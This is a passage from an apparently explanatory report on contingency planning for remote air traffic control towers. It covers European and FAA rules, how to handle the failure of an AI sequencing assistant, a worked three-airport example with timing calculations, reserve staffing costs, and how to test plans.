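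The simplest remedy may be to make the runway usable without the centre. The runway and the aircraft are still intact, so if someone at the airport can check that the runway is clear, switch on the lights and speak to the crew by radio, the turboprop can land at A with fuel to spare. The pilots' proposal allows for such a procedure, and EASA acknowledged in 2023 that one might solve the problem. The remaining disagreement is about airports without one. The pilots would stop airlines from relying on these airports as alternates, while the French authority would let the provider assess the risk in its own safety study.

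## What a contingency plan must specify

A contingency plan records decisions that must be made before a failure. After a remote centre fails, for example, the turboprop can land at A only if someone has already decided who will check the runway, who will speak to the crew and on which frequency. International and European rules require air traffic providers to have a plan but let them decide most of its contents, whereas the FAA prescribes the contents in detail.

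### Binding rules and guidance

The basic duty to plan for contingencies comes from ICAO's Annex 11, the international standards for air traffic services. *Legal Aspects of Contingency* quotes its requirement that authorities "shall develop and promulgate contingency plans" for actual or potential disruption. The standard binds states, which have to pass the duty on to their providers. Attachment C to the annex is only guidance and, according to EASA, treats contingency arrangements as temporary, for use until the ordinary service can resume. Pairing airports for a week after a fire is therefore a contingency arrangement, but a provider that keeps them paired for a year because it is short of staff has changed its ordinary service and needs to justify that separately.

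In the EU, Regulation 2017/373 binds providers directly. Point ATM/ANS.OR.A.070 of the consolidated text (EUR-Lex, 2023) requires providers to have contingency plans for all their services, covering events that cause "significant degradation or interruption". Under point ATS.OR.135, they must develop these plans in close coordination with neighbouring providers and, as appropriate, with airspace users. Neither point lists what a plan should contain.

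Other parts of the regulation set out some of what the plan must contain. Providers must have arrangements for reporting equipment failures immediately, procedures for transferring responsibility for flights, and emergency response plans coordinated with the organisations they work with. Before changing equipment, procedures or staffing, they must assess the safety of the change, including any planned degraded modes.

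EASA's remote tower handbook is guidance, so a provider can legally depart from it but must still satisfy its national authority that the service is safe. The January 2026 edition added nothing on contingency. In the consultation before the 2023 issue, the Swedish authority wanted providers to publish their contingency procedures where pilots would find them, such as on approach charts. EASA replied that it would review the issue in the next update of Regulation 2017/373. Its July 2026 proposal, *Regular update of the air traffic management / air navigation services rules*, mainly concerns weather services and lists no change to either contingency point.

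Other European guidance is older. The UK CAA's *Remote tower operations* (2021) reproduces the EASA text in force at the end of 2020, which has no separate section on moving to a contingency tower. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Contingency Planning of Air Navigation Services (including Service Continuity)* are advisory and refer to a 2005 EU regulation that is no longer in force.

The American counterpart is an order, the FAA's *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024), which binds the agency's own facilities and its contract towers. It defines three stages. A facility sends an "ATC-Alert" when it is still working normally but expects trouble or has lost a backup. It declares "ATC-Limited" if, for example, its staff are working from an alternate location, and "ATC-Zero" if it can't provide its services at all. The severed backup fibre in Philadelphia would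 have justified an alert, but nobody knew about it.

Under the FAA order, the manager of the affected facility or a delegate normally makes the declaration. If a facility stops responding, its main support facility or the national command centre can declare ATC-Zero for it. They must first try to find out what has happened, by calling office telephones, asking other organisations on the site, or sending FAA staff or the police to look.

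### Rules for a failed AI assistant

The two EU points and the FAA's list of common triggers don't mention AI, though the FAA's list includes the loss of critical automation, which could cover an AI assistant. But the FAA's two declared levels, ATC-Limited and ATC-Zero, depend on whether the facility can still provide its services and from where. If an assistant fails and the tower's controllers continue manually at half the usual rate, the tower meets none of the conditions for either level.

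The EU wording leaves a similar gap. Losing a sequencing assistant might well count as a significant degradation at a busy airport, but would not on a quiet morning. An assistant that keeps running with a wrong approach speed doesn't visibly degrade anything until two aircraft need the runway at the same time.

The rule on changes comes closest to covering AI. A provider that installs an assistant changes its system, so its safety assessment has to include any planned way of working without the assistant. The provider must also specify what it will monitor to show that the service remains safe. These requirements work best for failures the provider has foreseen. EASA's draft specifications for trustworthy AI could add more detailed requirements, but they were still proposals in 2026. For now, a provider has to write its own trigger for a failed assistant and can't rely on the general contingency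 rules for one.

### Decisions to make in advance

The trigger should be something staff can observe, such as a picture that has not updated for ten seconds. If the plan refers only to "serious degradation", the controller has to judge how serious a fault is while dealing with it. The controller should be able to declare a fault at one module without a supervisor, because finding one takes time. Someone outside the building also needs the power to declare the loss of a whole centre, in case nobody inside can.

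The plan must name a single authority for each airport at every moment. Approach controllers can hold aircraft or send them elsewhere, but under the FAA order they can't take over a tower's services. An American tower with no alternate location must say so in its plan, so that nobody expects another unit to run its runway.

A contingency plan must first cover aircraft already in the air, because they can't wait for staff to work out a solution. The FAA requires a procedure to account for every aircraft in the facility's airspace and on its runways and taxiways. This is especially important for student pilots, who may have no flight plan and be unknown to the approach controller.

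The plan should set the traffic limit as a number, because a tired controller may otherwise keep accepting more aircraft. Suppose each movement takes 1.5 minutes of the controller's attention with the assistant and 2.5 minutes without it, and the provider wants controllers busy no more than 60% of the time. The limit falls from 0.6 × 60 ÷ 1.5 = 24 movements an hour to 0.6 × 60 ÷ 2.5 = 14.4, rounded down to 14.

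The lower limit can't take full effect immediately. If half of the 24 movements are arrivals and the average flight lasts 45 minutes, nine aircraft are already on their way. At seven arrivals an hour, landing them all takes 77 minutes, so the last one arrives about half an hour late, which is as long as its final fuel reserve would last. The plan must therefore also specify how to decide which flights will divert.

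A contingency plan should set a maximum time for staffing a second position, so that managers know how close the spare controller has to be. It should also specify a fallback, such as closing an airport to new arrivals if the position is still unstaffed after seven minutes. Without a fallback, the first controller may keep waiting for help and delay reducing the traffic.

Staff also need a way to communicate when the normal systems are down. The FAA requires every plan to include telephone numbers and alternate methods of contact, and a paper copy to be kept in the operations room. If staff have to relocate, the plan must describe the destination well enough for a stranger to find it, and must cover transport, parking and a "go bag" of equipment such as headsets. These details matter because controllers can't start work until they reach the new site and get through any airport security.

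Pilots need to know which services are unavailable and what to do instead. The FAA requires facilities to write most of the notice to pilots in advance, leaving only details such as the date and time to fill in, and to name a second facility that can issue it. If a tower closes, the notice must give a common frequency on which pilots report their positions to each other. The tower's manager must agree this frequency with the airport so that the fire service can listen too. This agreement matters even more at an airport controlled remotely, because the person who would normally raise the alarm may be 200 kilometres away with a broken link to the airport. Someone at the airport should be able to call out the fire crew without going through the remote control centre.

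Neighbouring units must know about the traffic limit before they send more aircraft, and they must accept any tasks the plan gives them. In the United States, the manager of each support facility must agree electronically to the facility's part in the plan and confirm that agreement every year.

Finally, the plan must set conditions for returning to normal, because a system that restarts can fail again, as the British flight-planning system did. It must also account for the expected length of the outage. The FAA distinguishes repairs that take less than a day, up to a month, or longer. Controllers can hold departures for an hour, but if they expect their tower to be closed for three weeks, they need another place to work.

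### A one-page plan for three airports

Suppose one controller serves airports A, B and C with a Level 2 assistant that sequences arrivals and sends some instructions by data link. At 10:00 a pilot reports an engine failure and says they will land at C at 10:12. The controller keeps all three airports for the moment and calls a colleague. At 10:02 the assistant stops working. A turboprop is four miles from A, where a student is flying circuits, and an aircraft at B is ready to depart.

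The plan below is invented, but some lines put a real rule or recommendation into practice. The last column shows which.

| Item | What staff do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Act if the alarm sounds, if the assistant's display stops for ten seconds, or if the controller no longer trusts it | Illustration |
| Declaration | The controller says "assistant off" and presses a switch that stops it sending instructions. Nobody has to approve this | Illustration |
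| Authority | The controller holds all three airports until a colleague accepts one aloud | EU law requires a transfer procedure; the details are an illustration |
| Aircraft in the air | Call first where two aircraft need the same runway. Ask each crew for the last instruction they received | Illustration |
| Other airports | Keep departures from A and B on the ground | EASA guidance |
| Second position | A colleague reaches the spare module within two minutes and holds A and B within seven. Otherwise, A and B close to new arrivals | EASA guidance suggests considering a spare module and staff; the times and fallback are an illustration |
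| Traffic limit | Accept no new arrivals at A or B before the split, and at most 14 movements an hour per module afterwards | Illustration |
| Communications | Separate each airport's frequency as the colleague accepts it. Use the emergency radio if the main one fails | EASA guidance for the emergency radio; the rest is an illustration |
| Neighbouring units | The supervisor reports the failure and the limit to the approach units | EU law requires immediate failure reporting and coordinated planning; the division of work is an illustration |
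| Notice to pilots | The supervisor issues a prepared message about delays at A and B | Illustration, adapted from the FAA order |
| Rescue services | The controller alerts the fire crew at C. The supervisor checks by telephone that they have responded | EU law requires coordinated emergency planning; the steps are an illustration |
| Return to normal | Wait until C's runway is clear and the assistant has matched the real traffic for 15 minutes. Then return one airport at a time | Illustration |
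| Report | Tell the national authority within 72 hours if the event endangered an aircraft or could have | EU law |

The controller first calls the student, who could still turn towards the runway ahead of the turboprop. If the controller needs 45 seconds to understand the traffic, as in NASA's trial, and 16 seconds for each call and reply, the student receives the instruction about a minute after the failure, when the turboprop is two miles out. Calls to the turboprop, the damaged aircraft and the departure at B take another 48 seconds. The controller has therefore spoken to all four crews 109 seconds after the failure, just before the turboprop lands.

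This calculation also gives a limit for the traffic before the failure. If T is the time before the first aircraft needs the runway, u the time to understand the traffic and c the time per call, the controller can reach at most:

**n = (T − u) ÷ c = (120 − 45) ÷ 16 = 4.7**

That means the controller can handle four aircraft in the first two minutes, or three if they need 60 seconds to understand the traffic. If the assistant normally lets one person handle ten aircraft, no plan for those two minutes can make up for its loss unless most of the aircraft can safely wait.

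The controller also gets help two minutes earlier by calling a colleague at 10:00 because of the engine failure, instead of waiting until the assistant fails. A split takes three to seven minutes, so the colleague takes over A and B between 10:03 and 10:07. A provider that writes separate plans for the two events could easily miss this connection. Its emergency plan might even tell the controller to leave A and B to the assistant.

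### The people a plan depends on

The FAA requires managers to train all operational staff on their own facility's plan and on the plans of any facility they would support. The training must include lessons from earlier events. To take over from a failed assistant, a controller must also be able to do the assistant's work, not just have read the plan.

If the assistant rarely fails, controllers get very little practice working without it. A controller who spends 1,200 hours a year at a module works unaided for only 72 minutes of them if the assistant is out of service 0.1% of the time. Turning the assistant off for one shift in ten would raise this to 120 hours, but the provider would have to reduce traffic during those shifts, so controllers would practise mainly on easy traffic. They can practise difficult cases, including silent failures, in simulators without endangering anyone.

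Research on pilots suggests which skills need the most practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Controllers' work is almost entirely mental, so the result is a bad sign for them, although a study of 16 pilots can't show how quickly controllers lose their skills.

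Controllers need a separate licence endorsement for each airport, which adds to the training. Under EU licensing rules, a controller can go at most 90 days without using an endorsement, and the provider must also set a minimum number of hours. But hours are a weak measure of practice at a quiet airport. If an airport has six flights in a 16-hour day, a controller sees about three in an eight-hour shift, and probably no emergency for years.

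How licences should treat multiple mode isn't settled. When EASA consulted on this, the German controllers' union GdF wanted the licence to show that its holder may work in multiple mode, and with which combination of airports. Avinor opposed including either detail. They agreed that an endorsement for a group of airports shouldn't allow every combination of them, and that it should allow the holder to work each airport alone. The Swedish authority favoured a conservative approach until there was more experience. EASA left the question to a separate project on licensing.

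These details affect whether a split is legal. In the example, the first controller keeps C alone and the colleague takes A and B together. If the rules allow only approved combinations, the provider has to get the pair A and B approved as well as the group of three. If any two of the airports might be handed over, the provider needs approval for all three pairs.

Splitting also puts demands on the supervisor. IFATCA's *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025) describes a SESAR validation in which the supervisor struggled to identify traffic peaks and split the airports in time. In a webinar after the trial, a human factors specialist reported that workload rose for a few minutes while the controller built awareness of the traffic. The change of display also caused confusion. IFATCA notes that splitting en-route sectors takes little coordination with neighbours, while splitting airports can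 involve several other units. Supervisors therefore need to practise deciding early, and the plan needs to allow for workload rising before it falls.

A controller on call at home can't meet a seven-minute limit, but can relieve the staff later in a long outage. If the controller needed to split a sector is on a break nearby, that break isn't entirely free time. A provider that relies on controllers on break every day may have less rested controllers when an emergency comes.

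### Savings and spare staff

A 2019 report by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which IFATCA quotes, concluded that a remote centre must serve more than one airport to save money, and must serve them simultaneously to achieve the full saving. IFATCA also quotes a 2022 paper by Reuschling and Jakobi, which found that low-revenue airports without controllers could not afford to buy, install and maintain remote towers. The airports with the strongest financial reason to share one person therefore also have the least money to hire a second.

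Providers answer that a centre can pool its staff and send one spare controller to whichever module needs help, whereas each conventional tower needs its own spare. In theory, this works very well. If a centre serves 12 airports from four modules, and each module needs a second person 2% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more modules need help at once only 0.23% of the time, so one spare person would almost always be enough.

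The three-airport limit on endorsements undoes much of this advantage, because a spare person can then fully cover only one module.

| Staffing for 12 airports | People on duty | Saving compared with single mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single mode | 12 | None |
| Three airports per module, no reserve | 4 | 67% |
| One reserve qualified for all 12 airports | 5 | 58% |
| One reserve for each module | 8 | 33% |

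A saving of a third is still substantial, but it's half the saving calculated without a reserve. It also depends on the assumption that one person can safely handle three airports on an ordinary day. Pooling is less effective in bad weather, because one storm can leave several modules needing help at once.

Resting staff already supply part of the reserve. If controllers rest for half an hour after every two hours of work, four modules need five people, one of whom is always resting. But in this example, that person would be qualified for the module in trouble only a quarter of the time. Reserve controllers could spend their waiting time on the simulator practice they need anyway, as long as the simulator is close to the modules.

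IFATCA still did not support simultaneous service in 2025, and listed arrangements for system failures among the unsolved problems. It had softened its wording partly because it feared outright opposition would exclude it from discussions. The cost argument doesn't answer its objection, because the cheapest staffing leaves nobody to call when a system fails. A provider that includes reserve staff in its business case from the start can still argue well for multiple mode, though the saving is smaller. If it adds them later, it will be under pressure to remove them whenever money is short.

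### Testing the plan

The FAA requires every facility to rehearse an ATC-Limited or ATC-Zero event at least once a year. Staff walk through the plan in detail and simulate moving people and equipment, without affecting real traffic. A real ATC-Zero event doesn't count as that year's exercise. Within 30 days of the end of a real event, the facility must complete a report with lessons learned, and it must update the status of any unfinished improvements every 45 days.

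Walk-throughs are good at finding wrong telephone numbers, missing keys and tasks that two people each thought the other would do. But they can miss problems that arise only on unusual days, because the FAA requires the scenario to reflect a normal day, with typical staffing, traffic and weather. The British flight-planning system, for example, failed on a public holiday, when the engineer who could restart it was at home.

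The FAA scenario also starts when the facility declares the event, or immediately before, so it leaves out most of the time in which staff would have to notice a problem. When an assistant fails silently, noticing may be the hardest part, and an exercise that opens by announcing the failure can't test it.

A contingency tower allows a more realistic test. EASA lists training as one reason for a planned move to such a tower, so controllers could handle real traffic from it on a quiet morning to check the links, displays and logins. Measuring how long the move takes still requires an unannounced drill.

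One successful exercise a year is also weak evidence of reliability. A plan that fails one time in ten will still pass five annual exercises in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten, a provider would need 29 successes in a row, which would take 29 years of annual exercises. A centre with 30 controllers could do it in a few months by giving each of them a surprise failure in the simulator.

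Practice sessions should record how long each controller takes to notice the failure and how long the colleague takes to accept the other airports. If the plan allows seven minutes and the average is five, the plan may look safe even though one transfer in six takes nine. The provider then has to station the colleague closer, reduce the traffic or change the limit in the plan.
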